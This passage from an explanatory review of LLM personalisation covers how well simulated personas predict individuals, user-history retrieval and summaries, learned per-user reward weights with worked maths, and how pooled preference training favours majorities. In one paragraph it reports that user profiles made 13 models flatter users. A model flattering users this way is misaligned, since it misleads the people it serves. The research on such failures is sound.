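Another model gets the differences between the three people exactly right on each question but rates everyone 3 points too low on trust in doctors and 3 points too high on trust in the internet. It predicts 5, 1 and 3 for doctors and 6, 8 and 4 for the internet. Its accuracy is only 70%, although it correctly shows that Ron trusts doctors most and Sheila trusts the internet most. The first set of predictions would be better for a pollster who needs averages, but the second would be far more useful for adapting answers to each person. A few real survey answers would also be enough to correct its levels.

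Ahn and colleagues therefore scored the deviations. They subtracted the item mean from each answer and each prediction and calculated the squared correlation between the results across all pairs of people and questions:

R² = corr(z − z̄, ẑ − z̄)²

Here z is a person's answer, ẑ is the model's prediction and z̄ is the item mean. Predicting the item mean for everyone can look accurate, but it explains none of the variation in how people's answers deviate from that mean.

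Researchers rarely make this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 experimental papers that use simulated people, and only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six checked whether predicting the average answer to each question would have done as well.

### How much the models recover

Ahn and colleagues first used Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind the digital twins, because its participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. For 49 of these questions, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise, so most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's lasts at least a few weeks. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28% of the variance, compared with the 61.2% that a perfect predictor could explain.

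Of the 61.2 percentage points, only 6.4 came from people's general tendencies, and the model recovered about a third of that. The other 54.8 came from their responses to particular questions, and the model recovered about a tenth of that. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the 54.8 points, and would have recovered more if those answers had not contained noise.

The megastudy shows what each addition to the description contributes. These figures come from GPT-4.1 on 133 of its outcomes.

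| Prediction based on | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|
| An empty persona | 0.10% |
| A demographic profile | 2.19% |
| The full survey record | 4.44% |
| A regression on the full record, trained on other people's answers | 9.00% |

The full record explained twice as much of the variance as demographics did, but still only 4.44%. By the formula used earlier for demographic profiles, 1 − √(1 − R²), that reduces the typical error by about 2% compared with predicting the item mean. Explaining 61.2% would reduce it by about 38%. Participants answered the megastudy's questions only once, so nobody knows exactly how much of the variation in their answers is stable, but they came from the same pool.

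The 4.44% comes from information about the individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.04%. The 4.44% depends somewhat on the method. Subtracting the model's own average for each question from its predictions, instead of the human average, raises it to 5.70%.

The model's errors about averages outweighed this small gain. In the megastudy, predicting each item's mean for everyone was 76.9% accurate, compared with 75.8% for the twins. The item mean also did better in the three other datasets that Ahn and colleagues tested, including the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues released with their silicon sample. Item means require real answers, like the survey averages in Ratto's comparison, but their performance shows that a high accuracy score is weak evidence of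 knowledge about the individual.

This seems to conflict with the interview study, in which simulations beat the most common answer by 10 to 13 percentage points. The questions probably explain much of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family, work and politics, which people discuss when they tell their life stories, and the simulations with survey answers included replies to other parts of the same survey. Many outcomes in the megastudy were not related in this way to the twins' records. A better model could also have contributed, but in the megastudy neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro distinguished between people as well as GPT-4.1 did with the full record.

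Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. Ten questions asked whether participants supported particular policies, and 29 others covered unrelated tasks. People's stable responses to particular questions accounted for about half of the variance in deviations in both sets of questions (55.7% and 49.7%). Of that share, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points on the policy questions and only 0.4 on the others. The records contained each participant's party and ideology, which are good predictors of support for policies.

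Answers to political questions are not always easy to predict, however. Peng and colleagues found that the twins did worse on the megastudy's political outcomes than on others, even though they had the same kind of records. Only 12 outcomes were political, and they included less familiar issues, such as whether the government should regulate pricing practices, on which party membership may not predict a person's answer. A developer therefore can't tell from the topic alone where a description will help.

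### Missing information or a failure to use it

A model may predict a person's answer badly because the description lacks the relevant fact or because the model fails to infer the answer from it. Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison of policy questions with other questions can't distinguish these two causes. A developer would need more information about the user to fix the first problem and a better model to fix the second.

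The regression in the table used the same records as the language model and explained twice as much, which shows that the model missed some useful information. The gap was wider in Twin-2K-500, at 15.35% for the regression and 5.28% for the language model. But the regression was fitted to other participants' answers to the same question, so it could capture, for instance, that careful people tend to dislike a certain product, while the language model had to rely on general knowledge.

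The regression also fell far short of the stable 61.2%. In Twin-2K-500, it recovered about 10 percentage points that the language model had missed, but neither recovered the remaining 46 or so. A regression can overlook complicated patterns, so some of these 46 points might still be recoverable from the records. But 500 answers about personality and money probably don't contain most of what determines a person's reaction to an unrelated question. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz and dislikes coriander more than most people do, and no personality test would reveal both preferences.

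Training a model on human answers helps with the second problem if the training covers the questions the model will later answer. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when its prompt included interviews and survey answers. The same training with only demographic profiles produced an accuracy of 62.2%, so the model needed both the training and the more detailed personal information to reach the higher figure.

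Fine-tuning could make predictions worse on new questions. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on the megastudy. Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but did not teach the model who would give which answer. It recovered only 1.71 percentage points of people's responses to particular questions, down from 4.31, and its average answers were further from the human averages. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced the recovered share from 5.67 points to 0.52.

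Another model, fine-tuned on 170 experiments, had the same limit. It explained 7.57% of the variation in deviations in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77%. A developer who tests a personalised model only on the kinds of questions it was trained on could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will handle other requests.

Assistants face the same problem whenever a preference applies to only one kind of request. Ron wants trial results when he asks a medical question, but he may not want that kind of evidence when he asks how to prune a rose bush. A long profile will help the assistant answer the rose question only if it contains something relevant. The assistant could instead ask Ron or learn from his past choices, although those are also most useful for similar requests.

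### How a person varies with the situation

Even a complete record of someone's stable opinions would describe them only in general, and people act differently at work, at home and in a doctor's surgery. Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that this makes any fixed description inadequate, however detailed. They note that in personality research, most of the variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person from one moment to the next.

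They explain this by saying that everyone has several identities, such as parent, employee or friend, each with its own norms, and that the situation determines which one is active. In their account, behaviour has three inputs besides noise:

behaviour = f(stable traits, active identity, situation) + noise

A normal prompt gives the model a person's stable traits and the situation, and the model has to infer which identity the situation brings out. The simulated person can behave differently in different settings, but anyone else with the same description would change in the same way. Harry and Feng give the example of a city that tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore the city's text message but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A model given only the description "distrusts authorities" would predict that no warning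 works.

They also offer a proof that, under two assumptions, a fixed description cannot capture the part of a person's reaction to a situation that is specific to that person. The first assumption is that the description contains no information about that part beyond the person's type and demographics. The second is that the choice of situations in which researchers observe the person contains no such information either. The covariance between the simulated reaction and the person-specific part of the real one, which measures how far the two vary together, is then zero for any model.

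The first assumption does most of the work. It is plausible for a short list of attributes, but an interview can easily break it. Ron might tell an interviewer that he jokes about his health with friends and turns serious as soon as he sees a doctor. The transcript never changes, yet it tells the model how this particular man varies. Harry and Feng accept that the assumption is harder to defend for rich descriptions and fails for one built from a person's own behaviour in several settings. For small violations they derive a limit:

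|covariance| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

M is the largest size the reactions can have, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts of information that leak in through the description and the choice of situations. This limit is loose because the covariance of two quantities no larger than M can never exceed M², and the formula's limit already reaches M² when the total leak is 0.125 nats, less than a fifth of the information in a fair coin toss. We can therefore learn little from the proof about a two-hour interview.

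Harry and Feng tested an alternative to fixed personas, in which software first picks an identity to suit the situation and the model then acts it out. Their first test used 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts from different forums, and the posts were scored for personality. Stable differences between users accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users from fixed personas, the figure was 91%, or 80% if the prompt mentioned the forum. The new design reduced it to 29%. Real users' scores thus varied far more from post to post than simulated users' scores did, but the real scores also contain measurement noise, which looks the same as a change in behaviour.

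The new design did not capture how each individual varied. The correlation between simulated and real person-specific reactions was 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the new design. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more. These results fit the proof's prediction for fixed personas but give no evidence yet that switching identities solves the problem.

The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. An advertisement about managing blood pressure had appealed less to people who trusted or distrusted the healthcare system than to those in between. Harry and Feng tested whether simulations reproduced the direction of six effects that make up this pattern. Simulations with a fixed persona got five right. After the researchers added one neutral sentence naming the advertisement's theme,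 these simulations got none right, and the new design got two. Guessing would get three right on average, so the good result with the first prompt was probably luck.

The new design failed because it treated trust as a single scale, on which people could only become more or less sceptical. People at both ends of the real scale disliked the advertisement, perhaps for different reasons. Someone must also decide in advance which identities a person can have and what brings them out, and those decisions can carry stereotypes just as a written persona can. An assistant has more information than these simulations did, because its user is in the situation and can explain it.

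## How a model learns from one user's conversations and choices

An assistant that someone uses regularly accumulates a record of their questions, what they said about themselves and, if the product collects feedback, which of two answers they preferred. A developer can put old conversations, or a summary of them, into the prompt. Alternatively, the developer can use only the choices to estimate numbers that steer the model, but these estimates are very uncertain when there are only a few choices.

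### Retrieving a history or summarising it

Retrieval gives the model the user's own words, but only from the few past items that most resemble the request. Alternatively, a model can summarize the user's whole record once in a short profile, which is added to the start of every request. The model then can't use any details the profile omits.

*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression for a Frozen Agent* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared user summaries with retrieval, using an unmodified model with about 7 billion weights. Users typically had about 188 past items each. Each summary was about 250 tokens long and contained a description of the user's preferences, a few examples and some rules, such as giving three stars to a product that has a defect but still works. Two tasks tested how well the model imitated users. In one, it predicted which of 15 categories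 a user would choose for a news article, and in the other, how many stars out of five a user would give a product.

| What the model saw | Categories predicted correctly | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| A summary of the user's history | 74.5% | 0.455 |
| The 5 most similar past items | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| The 20 most similar past items | 79.0% | 0.250 |
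| The whole history | 71.5% | 0.280 |

The summary did about as well as five retrieved items on news categories, although a test with 200 users could easily miss a difference of a few points. It did far worse on star ratings. One sentence can convey that someone files celebrity news under "style", but "a fairly generous reviewer" doesn't show whether that person takes off one star or two for a broken zip, as old reviews with their ratings do. Consistent with this, the category predictions worsened most when the rules were removed from the summary, and the rating predictions when the examples were removed.

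When the model tested its summary on the user's past items and rewrote it to fix the errors, the later versions were not clearly better than the first. The model also predicted categories worse from the user's whole history than from five well-chosen items.

### Histories that don't mention the preference

Retrieval and summaries both rely on the record containing something relevant to the request. In *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the connection is indirect. They generated 3,504 simulated people who chat with an assistant about their jobs and hobbies in ways that hint at their personality. Each person then describes a distressing event, and the model has to respond with the method of managing emotions that suits their personality. In another task, the model has to decide whether the person's hobbies match the interests typical of their occupation.

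On the first task, models averaged 21.5% accuracy with no history, 18.4% with the full history, about 22% with retrieval and 24.2% with a summary. The test set contained only 128 people, so the full-history and summary scores each differ from the no-history score by only three or four people. Models fine-tuned on other invented users wrote the responses closest in wording to the reference responses, but chose the right method only 18.0% of the time. Fine-tuning worked much better on the occupation task, where it reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for summaries and 50% for guessing.

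The "right" method in this benchmark comes from published average associations between personality traits and ways of coping. A model could get a perfect score by treating everyone with the same trait alike, which is stereotyping by personality instead of by age or race. Jiang and colleagues warn that such associations should not override what a user has said. The models' low scores therefore don't show that real users would have been badly served. When Jiang and colleagues added a plain statement of the person's preferred method to the history, fine-tuned models chose correctly every time. This result is more useful to a developer than the low scores. It may be easier to ask Ron whether he wants reassurance than to infer it from what he has written about buses.

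### What goes wrong with real conversations

Invented users also tend to reveal themselves more clearly than real ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used 550 conversations between 50 real people and a chatbot. Human annotators checked each of three stages, in which a model extracts lasting facts about the user, selects those relevant to a new request and uses them in its answer.

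Extraction was less reliable than on synthetic conversations, and annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by recording that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user, for example by recording that someone who asked for a fictional cover letter had five years of marketing experience. A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements could catch many of these errors. When the researchers sent the facts it flagged back to the model for revision, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test on 250 facts.

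The models also selected too many facts as relevant. Each annotator thought about 20% of the facts should affect the answer to a given request, while the five models selected 40% to 60%. The models' selections matched one another more closely than the annotators' did, so checking them with a second model would not have revealed the problem. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After reinforcement learning on the annotators' judgements, 61% of the facts this model selected were ones the annotators also considered relevant, up from 27%. But it selected only 67% of the relevant facts, down from 94%.

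*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that user profiles and retrieved memories made 13 models more likely to personalise when it was not called for, offer a narrower range of responses and flatter the user.

In the last stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than a generic answer to the same request. Model judges were more favourable. Several gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the user's details openly, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators were almost indifferent to such mentions. A developer who relies on a model judge could therefore end up with an assistant that keeps mentioning what it knows about the user.

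The annotators had not held the conversations themselves. They could recognise a clumsy reference to someone's hobby, but they could only guess whether that person would have found the answer useful. The 54.6% might have been higher or lower if the users had judged the answers.

### Turning choices into weights

A learned user representation avoids the problem of putting a person into words, because it starts from what they chose. The usual reward model gives each answer one score for everyone. Researchers can instead have it give several scores, which are the same for everyone, and let each user weight them differently:

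r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is an answer and φ(x, y) is the list of scores. The user's weights are w_u, and the dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that the user prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(w_u · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose each answer has only two scores, brevity and warmth, and Ron has made three choices. For each choice, the table gives the scores of the answer he picked minus those of the answer he rejected.

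| Ron's choice | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A: the briefer of two equally warm answers | +1 | 0 |
| B: the warmer of two equally brief answers | 0 | +1 |
| C: an answer that was slightly longer and much cooler | −1 | −2 |

Call his weights b for brevity and m for warmth. The three differences in reward are then b for choice A, m for choice B and −b − 2m for choice C. The best weights are those that make his actual choices most probable. Let s be the shortfall for each choice, meaning 1 minus the probability that the weights give to what he picked. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each score:

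brevity: s_A − s_C = 0

warmth: s_B − 2s_C = 0

Choices A and C have the same shortfall, so their differences in reward are equal. That means b = −b − 2m, so m = −b. The difference for choice B is then −b, so s_B = 1 − s_A. Since s_B is also twice s_A, s_A is 1/3. The probability of choice A is therefore 2/3, which gives b = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and m ≈ −0.69.

Ron's representation is therefore (0.69, −0.69). It gives choices A and C a probability of 2/3 each and choice B, the exception, a probability of 1/3. The representation predicts that Ron will prefer a new answer 80% of the time if it is one unit briefer and one unit cooler than the alternative.

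Real systems use more scores, and nobody chooses them in advance. The software learns φ and the users' weights together from many users' choices. For a new user, it keeps φ fixed and fits only that user's weights, as in the example.

If a user's choices never conflict, unrestricted weights can grow indefinitely. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a penalty on large weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1. Under this rule, Ron could not have a negative weight for warmth, so the system would need a separate score that rewards coolness.

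The personal reward can then pick the best of several candidate answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that an ordinary model often produces an answer that suits the user if it makes enough attempts, but general reward models rarely pick it.

### Training the language model itself

Personalised direct preference optimisation, or P-DPO, does without a separate reward model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, represent each user by soft tokens in front of the prompt and train these tokens together with the language model. Suppose user u preferred answer y₁ to y₂ for request x. The objective uses the margin

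M(u) = β log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

and training minimises the average, over all recorded choices, of

−α log σ(M(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(M(u₀))

The model in training gives an answer y the probability π(y | x, u) when user u's tokens are in the prompt, and π₀ is the same probability in the original model. Each ratio measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The margin is positive if the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one, and the function σ turns the margin into a probability, as in Ron's example. The minus sign and the logarithm make the penalty large when that probability is low.

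The constant β controls how far the model moves from the original. Suppose training has made the preferred answer three times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely. With β at 0.1, σ(M) is only 54%, so the pressure to move further is still strong. With β at 1, σ(M) is 86%, and the pressure is much weaker.

In the second term, u₀ is a generic user with its own soft tokens. Training counts each choice twice, once as the choice of the person who made it and once as the generic user's. The constant α sets the balance between the two, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 in several tests. At α = 0, training would ignore who made each choice. A new user gets the generic user's tokens, which reflect what the users in the training data had in common.

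Each user's tokens can be a common set plus a personal offset. Kirk and colleagues instead built them as a weighted mix from a shared bank. This resembles the shared-basis reward, except that the mix is fed into the model rather than used to score its output.

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced the real preferences with simulated ones, in which seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. An empty summary is the shortest possible, so this is mathematically correct, and it shows that the tokens had encoded a preference nobody had described. But a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extended the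 preference far beyond the choices it came from.

They then trained on PRISM, the dataset of real people's preferences. GPT-4o, playing the users, chose P-DPO's answers over those of a model with the same user descriptions but no learned tokens in 62% to 66% of comparisons. The test covered only 76 requests from 20 users, and ties counted as wins for both sides. When Kirk and colleagues had real people compare P-DPO with pooled fine-tuning, which trains one model on everyone's choices without recording who made each one, P-DPO's advantage was marginal.

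### What users share and what is their own

There are several other ways to divide a representation into a shared part and an individual one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), in which an encoder network converts a user's choices into a list of numbers that a shared reward model takes as an extra input. In *PAL* (2024), each user has an ideal point, which is a mix of a few prototypes that all users share, and answers closer to that point score higher. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, and LoRe both use the shared-basis reward.

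| Method | Shared | Individual | What a new user provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | The fine-tuned model and, in one version, a bank of soft tokens | An offset or a mix of the bank | Nothing to get the generic tokens; personal ones need further fitting |
| VPL | The encoder and the reward model | Numbers that the encoder computes | Some choices, with no fitting |
| PAL | Prototypes and a way of measuring distance | A mix of the prototypes | Some choices, to fit the mix |
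| LoRe | Several scoring functions | Weights that add up to 1 | About 4 to 50 choices in its tests |
| PReF | Several scoring functions | Weights that can be negative | 10 to 20 choices between answers selected for that user |

PReF needs few choices partly because, after each one, it searches for the pair on which the remaining uncertainty about the weights matters most, instead of picking a pair at random. Ron's next pair would contain one answer that is much briefer and slightly cooler than the other, a combination that none of his three earlier pairs contained. In a test with real people, participants preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This result does not show how many of them would also have preferred an answer selected for somebody else to the default.

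Bose and colleagues compared most of these methods on PRISM, with 643 people in the training data and 643 newcomers who had supplied about four choices each. LoRe predicted 71.0% of the newcomers' other choices. PAL predicted 59.0% and VPL 58.2%, slightly below the 61.0% that a single reward model for everyone achieved. PAL had almost matched LoRe on people in the training data, with 70.8%, so a method can work well for existing users without helping newcomers. LoRe's accuracy on newcomers rose as they supplied more choices, while PAL's and VPL's hardly changed.

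LoRe's lead was smaller for people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 50 choices from each newcomer, it beat the single reward model by 2 to 6 percentage points. It did best with simulated users, correctly predicting over 93% of newcomers' choices. But those users' preferences were weighted mixes of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes, and real people's preferences may not fit it.

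*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It pairs answers that meet a user's particular requirements with answers that deliberately ignore them. Across three subject areas, VPL picked the right answer 58% to 67% of the time, and PAL did so about half the time, as guessing would. Gemini 3 Flash reached 72% to 76% without any information about the user. VPL and PAL were at a disadvantage because they were designed to learn from several requests per user and had to be adapted to a dataset with only one. Human raters also found the answers that ignored the user's requirements somewhat less helpful in general, which may explain how Gemini did so well without knowing anything about the user.

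Collecting comparisons from every user may not always be necessary. Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained a small ranking model that uses the user's existing history, and it matched several methods that need labelled choices. They trained and tested it on how closely a candidate response resembled text the user had written, which is a good measure for drafting emails in someone's voice. But Ron has never written an explanation of blood pressure, so the measure is little help in judging which one would suit him.

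### Too few choices, and old ones

When a user has made only a few choices, one more can completely change the representation. If Ron's fourth choice is the cooler of two equally brief answers, his weights grow to 1.10 and −1.10, and the predicted chance that he prefers a briefer, cooler answer rises from 80% to 90%. If he picks the warmer one instead, both weights fall to zero and the prediction is 50%. People often choose differently on another occasion, so a system that treats the weights as exact will sometimes become very confident because of one chance choice. Methods such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) try to track how uncertain the weights are.

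When a user has made no choices yet, a model has to rely on other people's. In the Reddit test, P-DPO gave its generic user long summaries like those the majority preferred, so a newcomer who liked short ones would have started with the wrong kind. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Personal to Collective*, report that combining a person's own history with knowledge from other users helps people with short histories. This presumably helps most when the newcomer resembles those other users.

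Tastes also change. The standard fit weights a two-year-old choice the same as one from yesterday, so a user with a long record needs many new choices to reverse an old preference. The ratings behind the personal tokens in Kirk and colleagues' experiment were about two years old when participants tried the model. A developer could give recent choices more weight, but that effectively leaves less data and makes accidental choices more influential. Written memories have a similar problem if an outdated fact remains alongside its replacement, and Zhang and colleagues leave how to update them to future research.

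### Preferences the shared part can't express

More choices don't help if a user cares about something the shared scores leave out. Ron wants trial results, but the scores measure only brevity and warmth. If two answers are equally brief and warm, and only one includes trial results, the difference in φ is zero, so the predicted probability that he picks either one is 50%, however often he has chosen answers with results. If answers with trial results also tend to be longer and cooler, the fitted weights will wrongly indicate that he prefers long, cool answers.

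This is most likely to happen to people with unusual preferences. The software learns a limited number of scores by reducing the average error across users, and a score that matters to only a few users reduces that average very little. More scores could include the ones that matter to these people, but the software would then have to fit more weights for each new user.

In VPL, the individual part can disappear altogether. Training maximises

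E [ log p(choice | z) ] − β KL( q(z | user's choices) ‖ p(z) )

where z is the user's list of numbers. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty for letting the distribution q, from which the user's numbers come, differ from a standard distribution p that is the same for everyone. If the reward model can predict most choices from the text of the answers alone, it can ignore z and avoid the penalty. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happened with more varied requests. Users with two or four different kinds of preference ended up with indistinguishable numbers, so the system worked like a single reward model and ignored minority preferences.

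Kim and Kim also tested the encoder by reversing every choice a user had made, which should produce an opposite representation. In one failed case, the representation stayed the same, so it contained nothing about what the user liked. Their own method trains the encoder to produce opposite representations for users with opposite choices, which made this failure less common. A developer could run this simple test on any system of this kind before telling users that it had learned their preferences.

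### Numbers that the user can't correct

Even an accurate set of weights is hard to interpret. In Ron's example, suppose the software had learned one score for the sum of brevity and warmth and another for the difference between them. His weights would then be 0 and 0.69 instead of 0.69 and −0.69, but every prediction would be the same. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the choices can't determine which version is right, because a matching change in the weights can offset any reversible mixing of the scores. So a developer can't simply label one of the numbers "warmth" and give Ron a slider for it.

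Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the shared part readable in *PersonaFactor*. They had a model explain why personalised responses suited their users, then grouped 186,253 explanations into 13 factors with names such as "cognitive load" and "constraint consistency". For each request, the system selects the relevant factors and adds them to the prompt along with items from the user's history. This did better than retrieval alone on four benchmarks. The factors only name what to pay attention to, so the model still has to work out from the history what this user wants.

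*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) turns a user's choices into a written description, as value profiles do with ratings. Ron could therefore delete a line that says he dislikes doctors. Kirk and colleagues' participants generally viewed methods that ask people for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics or chat history.

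Some systems use both kinds of representation, which can make a correction less effective than it looks. P-DPO, for example, can put a written description and the learned tokens in the same prompt. If Ron edited the description to ask for some encouragement, the tokens fitted to his old choices would still favour cool answers until the developer refitted or removed them.

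## How training on pooled feedback decides whose preferences count

When a developer fine-tunes one model on many people's judgements without recording who made each one, the training determines whose preferences the model will serve. Training counts each comparison as a vote and combines the votes into one score for each answer. An answer that many people slightly prefer can therefore score higher than one that fewer people badly need.

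### One reward for everybody

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the function that turned differences in reward into probabilities in Ron's example. Ron's rewards depended on his own weights, but in pooled training r includes nothing about the user, so an answer gets the same reward for every user.

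Suppose 100 people ask how to lower their blood pressure. Answer A is short, while answer B also explains what to do about the side effects of tablets. Sixty of the people take no tablets and prefer A, which is worth 1 point more to each of them than B. The other 40 take tablets, and getting A instead of B costs each of them 3 points. The training data show only that 60% chose A. The reward model fits these data best when σ(r(A) − r(B)) is 0.6, which means

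r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

A gets the higher reward, although giving everyone A instead of B would leave 60 people better off by 1 point each and 40 people worse off by 3 points each, a net loss of 60 points. The reward would be the same if those 40 people lost 0.1 points each or 300, because a comparison records which answer someone chose, not how much it mattered to them.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the majority's advantage. In theory, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(c × reward), where c is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, this policy gives A 60% of the time when c is 1 and 98% of the time when c is 10. Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that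 strong optimisation can turn small errors in the reward into large changes in behaviour.

### When each person can have a different answer

A learned user representation can remove the conflict. If the model gives A to the 60 and B to the 40, the total is 60 points higher than if everyone gets B and 120 points higher than if everyone gets A.

The model has to know which user is which, however. If it is right about each user with probability q, the total compared with giving everyone B is

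60q − 120(1 − q) = 180q − 120

This is positive only if q is above two thirds. A developer who knew the stakes could do better by giving A only to users who were at least 75% likely to want it, but a developer can't learn the stakes from the choices alone. Most requests are probably less divisive than this one, which would fit P-DPO's marginal advantage over pooled fine-tuning.

Individual representations help much less if everyone has to get the same answer. Suppose the model is writing a leaflet for a surgery's waiting room. The surgery may know that 40 of its 100 patients want the passage about tablets, but it still has to decide whether their needs outweigh the convenience of the other 60. The fitted weights alone can't settle this, because they grow when someone chooses consistently, and people can consistently choose the shorter answer without caring much about it.

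### Pooled training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college, and the hidden context is income. Most of the customers who rate its answers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but can seriously harm the students who need the money.

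They proved that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. When such a model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the actual one, which is the answer's Borda count. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

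This does not always harm minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking matches average benefit if people's disagreements about every answer follow the same random pattern. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because people disagree much more about it than about other advice. No method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Giving more weight to people with strong preferences is not always good either, since Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

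Developers can detect some hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on comparisons that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets without labels. Such a drop suggests that people are judging by different standards, though it doesn't show which standard a model should follow.

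### Which answers are on the ballot

A Borda count also depends on which other answers people compared. Suppose the model in the blood pressure example generates a third answer, B2, a clumsier version of B that all 100 people rank just below B. A wins 60% of comparisons with both B and B2, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B2, so its count is 0.7. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Adding B2 helps the 40 people who prefer B, but adding a clumsier copy of A would have helped the majority.

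This matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can delete exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but it works only as well as the developer's measure of similarity.

The opposite problem occurs when an answer is never offered, so nobody can choose it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this is with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. On most requests, two of the answers expressed opposite values, such as religious and secular advice for someone dealing with a loss. The third was balanced,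 and the fourth was a model's default.

People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and security. The range of values in these answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. Four answers from the same model usually included none that favoured tradition, and making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

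If someone who wants religious comfort sees four secular answers, their choice shows only which secular answer they prefer. A reward model can't learn that they want religious comfort from more choices of this kind, whether it pools everyone's data or represents each user separately. The researchers found that several standard training methods struggled to learn traditional preferences even from PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models.

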